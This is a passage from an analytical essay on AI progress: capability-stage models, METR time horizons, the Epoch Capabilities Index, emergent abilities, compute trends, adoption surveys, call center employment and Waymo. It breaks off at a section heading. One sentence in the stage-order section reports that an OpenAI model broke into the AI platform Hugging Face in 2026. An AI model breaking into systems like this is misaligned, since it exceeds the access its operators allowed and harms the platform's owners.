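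The evidence for the order is weaker if a level begins only when AI does that kind of work reliably. AI can now help prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, yet agents still fail at much ordinary research work. Humanity's First Exam also found errors on questions that most people can answer in about a minute. AI has therefore reached level 4 in mathematics without completing level 3. The order also depends on leaving out specialized systems, since AlphaFold was helping biologists before ChatGPT existed.

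The order that Huang and Rust proposed is easier to test because they describe each stage and give examples. Their four stages make six pairs, and they predict which stage in each pair comes first. The result depends on what counts as mechanical work. Huang and Rust count search engines, which find relevant pages without understanding them, and contrast them with a future machine that could read all the pages and answer the question directly. Search engines did come before chatbots that do roughly this. If mechanical work means routine processing of information, it came before the analytical, intuitive and empathetic kinds, so all three predictions about it were right.

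But Huang and Rust also classify waiters and taxi drivers as mechanical workers, and much of what waiters do is physical. AI writes software, drafts contracts and comforts people in text, while people still carry most of the food to restaurant tables. The three predictions fail for this kind of mechanical work because AI became useful at analytical, intuitive and empathetic tasks first. Waiters need manual dexterity and the ability to interpret everyday scenes reliably, both of which Chilson and Schwitzgebel give as examples of things that people do effortlessly and AI struggles with.

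A doctor's work shows the same reversal within one job. Huang and Rust class listening to a patient's heartbeat as a mechanical task and giving a cancer diagnosis as an empathetic one. AI can now write the explanation of a diagnosis, but a person usually still has to listen with the stethoscope. In the University of Sydney's article, Riemer and Peter write that AI will outperform nearly all of us at "explaining a diagnosis empathetically", though they cite no measurements.

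Current AI systems also have some of the qualities that the stages group together without having others. Huang and Rust wrote that the advantage of mechanical AI over people is its "extreme consistency". Ordinary software is still consistent in this way, but language models, which are far better at creative work, are less so. Current models also do intuitive work without learning from experience, although intuitive AI was supposed to learn this way and so be less likely to repeat mistakes. Riemer and Peter give the example of an OpenAI model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 and was unchanged afterward.

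Because AI abilities do not arrive in a fixed order, a warning sign that many people rely on does not work. Someone who took the lack of robot waiters as proof that AI was still at an early stage would not have expected it to help prove the Riemann hypothesis. It would also be a mistake to infer from that proof that AI had passed all the earlier stages and could do the work of a restaurant kitchen.

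## Benchmark trends and controlled experiments on the pace of progress

Even if AI abilities arrive in no fixed order, AI could improve at a regular rate on each kind of task. People who defend this assumption usually point to one of two graphs. The first plots the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and it curves upward so sharply that it looks like an explosion. The second combines scores from dozens of benchmarks, and it has looked like a straight line over the past two years.

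### How METR measures time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, tests what AI can do on its own. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert, and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. Understanding AI describes one that takes programmers about eight hours, which is to speed up a program for testing stock trades by writing custom code for graphics chips.

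METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks under timed conditions and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid human times and uses an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each AI attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits this curve to the results:

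P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. An AI with h = 4 hours and β = 1 would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon would therefore be one hour.

A four-hour horizon means that an AI succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people four hours. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The success rate is an average across tasks, and it can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

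The human times also come from people who are new to the code. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as these testers on maintenance tasks from METR's software. An AI with an eight-hour horizon may therefore save an experienced employee less than an hour.

### Doubling times and their uncertainty

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced the current set of tasks in January 2026, increasing their number from 170 to 228. It gives three doubling times for the longest horizon any model has achieved so far, each calculated from a different starting year.

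| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 to 2025 | 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of tasks affects these figures. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old set of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

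Errors in the human times matter less for the pace. If every task really took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with several treatments of the human data, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that was proportionally larger for longer tasks could still distort the doubling time, for example if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers.

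The horizons of individual models are much less certain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those.

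Small choices have large effects because there are so few long tasks. In a March research note, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours. Almost all of the drop came from five machine-learning tasks. Fitting other reasonable curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

The same note reports that Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Failures on very easy tasks can lengthen a model's horizon because they make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

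In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert, METR had logged no further updates by early October. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* on 20 November.

The new tests include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models are weaker at tasks that require judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

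Part of the reason may be how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to success, works best if a computer can check the answer. A computer can check code and many mathematical answers, but it can't quickly check whether a new research direction is good. METR's long record of steady growth mostly covers tasks that a computer can check.

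Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is already large in practice. Naam extended METR's trend to newer models and compared the results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. This could explain part of the difference, because if 15% of tasks are impossible, an AI has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80%.

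Very high reliability is even harder to measure. METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of the tasks. Because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar, METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble them, but nobody has the data to check.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

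A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As Epoch AI explains, it draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. Lewis gives the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. With α = 1, a model two units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 88%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%, so the two models are three units apart. If the stronger model scores 50% on a second benchmark, that benchmark is two units harder than the first. Epoch AI uses models that took both benchmarks to compare models that never took the same test.

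The size of a unit on the index is arbitrary. GPT-5 scored 2.7 when the index was new and scores about 150 now, because Epoch AI changed the scale. The index can track benchmark performance even if a single number like this cannot represent intelligence.

The best score rose by 6 points a year among models that do not reason step by step. Epoch AI finds that it has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* gave a similar rate of 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. Epoch AI also finds that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

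Progress may have sped up again since. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Globaia's dashboard, which uses Epoch AI's data, now shows a top score of 174. At 14 points a year, that 20-point rise would have taken 17 months, but it took at most 13. Part of the rise could come from revisions to the index, but METR found a similar speedup at Anthropic. It estimates that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders can't check this estimate in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

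### One trend in three units

Time horizon growth looks exponential and ECI growth looks linear, but both are consistent with the same pace of progress. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical AI whose 50% time horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles every six months. The last column gives its success rate on a fixed set of four-hour tasks, with β = 1.

| Year | Horizon in hours | Horizon in base-2 log-hours | Four-hour tasks solved |
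|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | −2 | 6% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 4 | 64 | 6 | 94% |
| 5 | 256 | 8 | 98% |

The same AI progress looks different depending on the measure. Growth is exponential in hours and linear in log-hours, while the share of tasks solved follows an S-curve. A reader who saw only the first column might think AI was accelerating, and one who saw only the last might conclude that it slowed sharply after year 3.

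METR's tasks range in length from about one second to 20 hours, a span of 16 doublings. If their lengths are spread evenly across those doublings, each doubling of an AI's time horizon lets it solve about another 6% of the tasks, which is the figure Lewis found in METR's data. The share of tasks solved therefore rises in nearly a straight line while the time horizon rises exponentially.

Lewis argues that hours are a poor unit for capability. The increase from Opus 4.5's 293 minutes to Opus 4.6's 719 was larger in hours than all the progress in the history of computing up to Opus 4.5. In doublings, the increase was 1.3, compared with about 13 from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.5, and most people would find this description more sensible.

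Lewis also suggests that the exponential curve in METR's graph comes from how long tasks take people. On this view, the time a person needs grows exponentially with a task's difficulty, so AI that gets better at handling difficulty in equal steps will complete exponentially longer tasks. Lewis accepts that hours still matter in their own right, since time is what people and companies save.

Equal steps on a logarithmic scale of task length are not always equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AIs to estimate how difficult each of METR's tasks is for AI, and compared this with how long the task takes people. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

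Their correction changes the horizons of older models such as GPT-4o more than the overall trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, and when they estimated ability directly from the AIs' successes, the results almost matched METR's original graph. But they see no reason to expect the relationship between time and difficulty to hold for tasks longer than today's. If tasks that take a month are barely harder for AI than tasks that take a week, horizons could rise sharply without much progress. If they are much harder, horizons could stall while AI keeps improving.

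### Exponential, faster than exponential or S-shaped

For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the curve that leads to a finite-time singularity. The doubling time has shortened since then, but the few years of noisy data fit both faster-than-exponential growth and a switch to a steeper exponential in 2024.

The post *METR Time Horizons* takes the second view. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from about 3.3-fold, and expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been raising reinforcement learning's share of their computing budget from a very low level. With a fixed budget, raising the share from 1% to 50% would increase spending on reinforcement learning 50-fold, but after that, spending could at most double.

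The case for faster-than-exponential growth starts from the fact that people often failed METR's long tasks too, and that METR's human times leave those failures out. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore compares AI's success rates with people's actual success rates and looks for the task length at which the two are equal.

This measure can become infinite while the AI changes very little. For example, if people have a 50% horizon of two hours and β = 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of four hours and β = 1.5 succeeds more often than people on tasks of up to 16 hours. If the AI's 50% horizon stays at four hours but its β falls to 1.25, that limit rises to 64 hours, and at β = 1.1 it is 4,096 hours. At β = 1, the AI succeeds more often than people on tasks of every length, so the measure is infinite.

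Such an infinite horizon would mean only that AI beats these testers on tasks of any length, assuming both curves hold far beyond the longest task anyone has tried. The trend in β is also weak. According to a comment under *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, the trend across companies became statistically significant only with Opus 4.5. METR found that using one β for all models predicted unseen results better than giving each model its own, so some of the apparent change is probably noise.

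METR rejects an S-curve for a different reason: growth in time horizon has shown no sign of slowing. That is a good reason not to draw a ceiling on the graph, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling. The table compares exponential growth with two S-curves. All three start at 1 with a growth rate of 1, or very close to it.

| Time | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
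|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 5 | 148 | 129 | 60 |
| 7 | 1,097 | 523 | 92 |

At time 2, the exponential is only 6% above the S-curve with a ceiling of 100. METR's estimate for a single model is often uncertain by about a factor of two, and the gap between the curves doesn't get that large until that S-curve is halfway to its ceiling. Data from many models can reveal a slowdown somewhat earlier, but METR warns that when only the left side of an S-curve is fitted, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings.

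The record so far is therefore strong evidence that AI progress had not stopped by 2025, but weak evidence about whether it will stop later. Any ceiling on these software tasks probably lies above the level AI has reached, though the data fit a ceiling just above that level about as well as a distant one.

### Experiments on sudden jumps

Trend graphs can't show what caused a change, because they compare models that differ in size, data, design and training. In an experiment, researchers can vary one of these at a time. The best-known experiments on the pace of progress tested whether AI gains abilities gradually or suddenly. This matters for stage models because a sudden gain looks like the start of a new stage.

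*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extending the trend from smaller models. The paper collects dozens of examples. GPT-3 models got almost no arithmetic problems right until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then their accuracy jumped. If abilities generally appeared this way, nobody could predict the next one from a smooth trend.

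Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule could create the jump. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has ten parts and the model independently gets each part right with probability p, it gets full credit with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each part | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
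| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column rises smoothly, but the right column stays near zero and then shoots up. Schaeffer and colleagues kept the GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers and changed only the scoring, giving partial credit for answers that were nearly right. Most of the jump disappeared. Using more test questions, they also found that the smaller models had been slightly better than chance. In a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image models, which nobody had thought had any, by choosing a suitable scoring rule.

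Wei and colleagues had already mentioned that strict scoring might disguise gradual progress. Some jumps still matter, because a program with one wrong line may be useless to its user, and all-or-nothing scoring is right for that user. Gradual progress can therefore still produce a sudden change in what AI is good for, but researchers are more likely to anticipate it if they measure progress on the parts of a task.

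Later work found a second way in which smooth change can look sudden. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many small models at each size, varying only the random starting point. On some tasks a model either learned the skill or didn't, with few results in between. The chance of success rose gradually with model size, but a researcher who trained only one model of each size could see a sharp jump, which would reflect a real difference between those models.

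Lewis (2026) uses an argument similar to Schaeffer's to question the acceleration of 2024. METR's shortest tasks are single steps, such as choosing the right file, while its longer ones require many steps in a row. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. As models finished the short tasks and moved on to the long ones, their scores would have started to rise faster even if underlying progress had been steady.

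The ECI may have a similar problem, since the benchmarks added from 2024 onward distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Both measures could show the same false acceleration. Consistent with this, Lewis notes that WeirdML, a single benchmark that distinguishes between models less sharply, shows no acceleration. But the new benchmarks arrived at about the same time as reasoning models, so the data can't separate the two explanations, and Lewis calls the evidence "far from conclusive". Epoch AI had itself questioned whether the acceleration extends beyond programming and mathematics. A change of tasks in 2024 also can't explain a speed-up that began in late 2025.

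### Growth in compute

A linear trend in ability could still depend on inputs that grow exponentially. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which would multiply it by 10 billion in a decade. They call this estimate conservative because it assumes that better algorithms contribute a threefold gain each year, while some studies put that gain at sixfold.

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That growth is still exponential, but slower than in 2023, when it was roughly sixfold.

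How much this matters depends on how ability grows with compute. In the linear case, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same amount of ability. The table shows this case for the ECI, on the assumption that a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to effective compute multiplying each year by 1.5 from hardware, 2.5 from investment and 3 from algorithms.

| What grows | Effective compute per year | ECI points per year |
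|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms as estimated | 11.25-fold | 14 |
| Chip supply 2.5-fold, algorithms threefold | 7.5-fold | 12 |
| Hardware and algorithms only, investment flat | 4.5-fold | 9 |
| Hardware only | 1.5-fold | 2 |

A large drop in compute growth leads to a much smaller drop in ability growth. The second row is only a rough guide because the estimate covers sales to the whole industry, and a leading laboratory can increase its own compute faster than that by taking a larger share.

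If compute stops growing exponentially altogether, each tenfold increase can take much longer than the last. An industry that starts with one unit of effective compute and adds one unit a year has ten units after 9 years, but needs another 90 to reach a hundred. In the linear case, each tenfold increase adds the same amount of ability. AI would keep improving, but the next stage could be centuries away. This scenario is compatible with the weak version of the steady-pace assumption, in which progress never stalls for good, but not with the strong version.

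Exponential growth in chips has to end eventually. If chip sales, measured in computing power, kept growing 2.5-fold a year for ten years, they would be about 9,500 times as large. Cheaper hardware would account for a factor of 58, so buyers would have to spend about 165 times as much as they do now. Better algorithms could replace some of this spending, and algorithms could improve faster if AI speeds up research.

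The recent past also doesn't fit a simple link between chips and ability. Growth in chip sales fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year at about the same time as growth in the ECI rose from 6 to 14 points a year. One explanation is that laboratories were still putting chips from the 2023 boom to use. Another is that reinforcement learning produced more ability from the same compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier rather than from greater research effort. If that was a one-time gain, the slower growth in chip sales should eventually slow progress on the benchmarks.

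The best models are becoming more capable, and existing abilities are also getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even without further growth in investment, better hardware and algorithms would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs a billion dollars of computing today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years.

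## Adoption and employment data on how AI spreads

Falling costs make AI affordable for more kinds of work, but people and firms still have to start using it. The steady-uptake assumption is that they do so at a constant rate. To test it, we have to distinguish between what AI can do, how many people have tried it, how much work it does, and how much more people produce because of it.

The share of people who use AI can be much larger than the share of working time they use it for. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis reported in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that 54.6% of US adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, but that workers used it during only 5.7% of their working hours. Trying a chatbot takes a minute and often costs nothing. Before a firm can regularly give AI some of its work, it has to find tasks that AI does reliably, connect the AI to its data and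 decide who is responsible for mistakes. Output then rises only if the rest of the firm can use the extra work.

Estimates of what AI can do also depend on the test. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, describes two tests that gave very different results in March 2026. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations that take professionals seven hours on average. On 220 of these tasks, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as equal to or better than a person's 83% of the time. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that take a person several days, and the best AI matched the human standard on 4.17% of them. Someone who took the first figure as the share of office work ready for automation would expect much faster adoption than someone who took the second.

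### Surveys of people and firms

The St. Louis figures come from a national online survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They explain to several thousand adults what generative AI is, then ask whether the respondents use it for their job and outside work. The US Census Bureau asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks, so a bakery that used a chatbot only to write a job advertisement could truthfully answer no.

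The share of businesses answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024 and 9.7% by August 2025, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025). For each survey, the table gives k from Huang and Rust's replacement equations, which here is the yearly rate at which the remaining nonusers start using AI. The first row assumes that almost nobody used generative AI before ChatGPT came out.

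| Group | Period | Share using AI | k per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults under 65 | November 2022 to August 2024 | 0% to 44.6% | 0.34 |
| US adults under 65 | August 2024 to August 2025 | 44.6% to 54.6% | 0.20 |
| US businesses | September 2023 to February 2024 | 3.7% to 5.4% | 0.04 |
| US businesses | February 2024 to August 2025 | 5.4% to 9.7% | 0.03 |

The rate of uptake among adults fell by about two-fifths, probably because the keenest people started first, but another ten percent of adults still started within a year. The rate among businesses was low and roughly constant, but with adoption under 10%, a nearly straight line is also consistent with the early part of an S-curve.

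People who already use AI also seem to be using it more. The number of users grew by 22% in the year to August 2025, while the share of working hours that involved AI grew by 39% in nine months, from 4.1% to 5.7%. A forecaster who counted only users would miss much of the growth.

Generative AI has spread faster than earlier technologies did at the same age. Three years after IBM launched its personal computer, 19.7% of adults used a computer, and 30.1% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because early computer users had to buy an expensive machine, while most people could open ChatGPT on a device they already owned.

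### Call center jobs

Employment data provide a more direct check on Huang and Rust's model, which predicts that call center agents and taxi drivers will lose their jobs first, with the fastest losses in the first year.

Global call center employment grew for more than a decade but has since fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the eight most recent quarters and in no other quarter since 2009.

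A loss of 5.3% in about two and a half years is roughly 2% a year, which would leave half of the jobs after 30 years if it continued. However, Revelio Labs found that the declines have deepened and the latest was the steepest, the opposite of what a constant k implies. The pattern looks more like the slow start of the Bass model's S-curve, although eight quarters are too few to show how far the decline will go.

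The timing also fits poorly with the idea that simple automation takes call center jobs. Employment grew for decades while phone menus handled routine calls, and the decline coincided with chatbots that can hold a conversation. In middle-income countries, call center headcount rose and fell with other office jobs until ChatGPT came out. Since then it has stalled or fallen, while other office jobs have kept growing. A general slump in office work therefore can't explain the decline, but a cause specific to call centers could, such as customers solving more problems on websites.

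The Philippines, one of the main locations for this work, has continued to add jobs. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that contact centers and related business services there added a net 60,000 or so workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. The global decline started in high-income countries, so some of the Philippine growth may be work that moved from those countries. AI might encourage such moves. Emma Harrington, an economist whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, thinks countries can trade labor more easily once technology lowers language barriers.

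Philippine employers have become less optimistic, though. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that the outsourcing industry's association had planned for 2.5 million workers by 2028 but now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million, compared with 1.9 million in 2025. The association forecasts that revenue will grow 5.3% in 2026 and employment 3.6%. In 2023 the figures were 9.2% and 8.2%, so the gap between revenue and employment growth has widened from 1 percentage point to 1.7. Not all of this is due to AI. US politicians want to discourage companies from moving call centers abroad, which could make clients hesitate to expand in the Philippines.

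Headcounts in the Philippines can also overstate how much work people have, because employers may put staff on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without formally ending their employment. Ammachchi reports allegations that one company, TTEC, did this to at least 1,500 call center employees. Some of the employees blamed a client that had ended its contract, which may not have been related to AI.

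The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which customer support workers with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. At that rate, employers would need 13% fewer hours of work to resolve the same number of issues, but lower costs could bring in more issues.

The forum post *Where will call center workers go* argues that the number of calls to answer is fixed. A human agent costs $2 to $10 per call and an AI agent costs pennies. The post attributes the slow pace of automation to technology that isn't good enough yet, and mentions companies that dismissed call center staff and soon rehired them. With such a large cost difference, the rate of replacement could stay close to zero for years, then rise sharply once AI handles difficult calls well.

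### Driverless taxis

Ridership at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides a check on Huang and Rust's other example. Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* reports that the company gave 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 500,000 less than two years later. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* gives a figure of 250,000 rides a week for April 2025.

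Waymo's weekly rides grew fivefold in the first 11 months but only doubled in the next 11. The increase was close to linear, with 200,000 weekly rides added in the first period and 250,000 in the second. But much of this growth came from opening in new cities. If ridership in each city follows an S-curve and Waymo opens in new cities at a regular pace, total ridership can rise almost linearly even though growth within each city is uneven.

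The rides have also replaced very few drivers so far. If a full-time taxi driver gives 100 rides a week, 5,000 drivers could provide 500,000 rides a week. Some passengers might otherwise have walked or driven themselves, so the number of jobs lost could be even smaller.

Uptake can even reverse. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway. In a separate incident, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It was the second such pause of the year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo had made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.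 City rides continued at more than half a million a week.

Waymo calculates that in 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing. He also thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. A car can be safer than people on average and still lose permission to drive on a freeway because it handles one kind of situation badly.

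As long as Waymo depends on outside investment, the number of driverless taxis will also depend partly on what investors and lenders are willing to fund. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The division contains other businesses too, so Waymo's own loss is unknown.

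### Young workers and slower hiring

If enough people leave each year, employers can shrink a workforce without dismissing anyone by not replacing some of those who leave. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, puts annual turnover in US contact centers at 30% to 45%. It cites official figures showing that the number of US customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000. If 30% of representatives leave each year, employers could have made this cut over two years by leaving about 6% of vacancies unfilled.

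First-time job seekers would then be the most affected. Irwin and Brown (2026) likewise suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI's effects may be showing up as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

Several studies have looked for this effect in young people's employment, with mixed results. Using US payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers in less exposed jobs. An earlier version, from November 2025, put the relative decline at 16%. The Straits Times reports that weaker hiring accounts for most of the gap, and that the researchers call their figures early indicators that don't establish a cause. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, which may have hurt hiring in technology more than elsewhere.

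The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, with no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests some other cause there.

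The US result is compatible with studies that find no effect on the whole economy. Yale's Budget Lab, for example, found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment in June 2026. If young people in highly exposed jobs made up 2% of the workforce, a 19% fall in their number would reduce total employment by less than 0.4%, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

Workers who leave call centers usually find other jobs, but the new jobs are seldom better. Revelio Labs found that 10.8% of those in middle-income countries who moved to a new job went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

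### More code, but not as many more releases

Programmers use AI more heavily than most workers, so their field should be among the first to show whether more activity leads to more output. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

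The extra code may still be useful despite this difference. Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, they can produce 30% more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, they could produce only 56% more.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that the extra changes were not obviously worse, but weaker evidence that the firm produced twice as much value, because developers who have to meet a target can split their work into smaller changes.

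Downloads depend on people's time and interest, which faster programming cannot supply. If every developer releases 30% more apps and customers install the same number as before, each app gets fewer downloads on average. Customers may still benefit if the wider choice includes something that suits them better, but download figures wouldn't show it.

### The productivity J-curve

Economists have a more hopeful explanation for a weak link between new technology and output. Firms that adopt a major technology must first spend time and money reorganizing, so their measured productivity may follow a J-shaped curve, stagnating or falling before it rises.

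Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and their firm assigns ten of them to redesign its processes. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%. If the new processes later allow each of the 100 employees to produce 1.3 units, output rises to 130. The redesign was a valuable investment, but while it was under way, the statistics showed only the loss of ten units.

In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) compare AI with the electrification of factories. Replacing steam engines with electric motors brought modest gains at first. Productivity surged only after factory owners rearranged their buildings and production lines to suit the motors. The researchers, all at Microsoft Research, think most organizations are still at the first step with AI. For example, an employee drafts a document faster, but approval takes just as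 long as before.

They propose their own stage model. In the first stage AI helps with single tasks, in the second it takes over routine ones, and in the third firms rebuild their processes around it. They see four obstacles to the third stage: a lack of trust and clear accountability, data that machines can't easily use, processes designed for people, and incentives to improve an existing business instead of replacing it. But they treat the third stage as certain to arrive, because they think a new competitor without old systems will sooner or later show that it works.

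That argument resembles the claim that a singularity is only a matter of time, and it has the same weakness. Competition makes firms likely to rebuild their processes where doing so is profitable, but it can't ensure that it will be. Disappointing productivity figures are also as consistent with the J-curve as with a technology that will never deliver much. A better test would be to compare firms that have already rebuilt their processes with similar firms that have not. Coding is a natural place to look because Rothschild and colleagues name it as one of the first fields where such rebuilding has begun.

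### The case for slow diffusion and the reply

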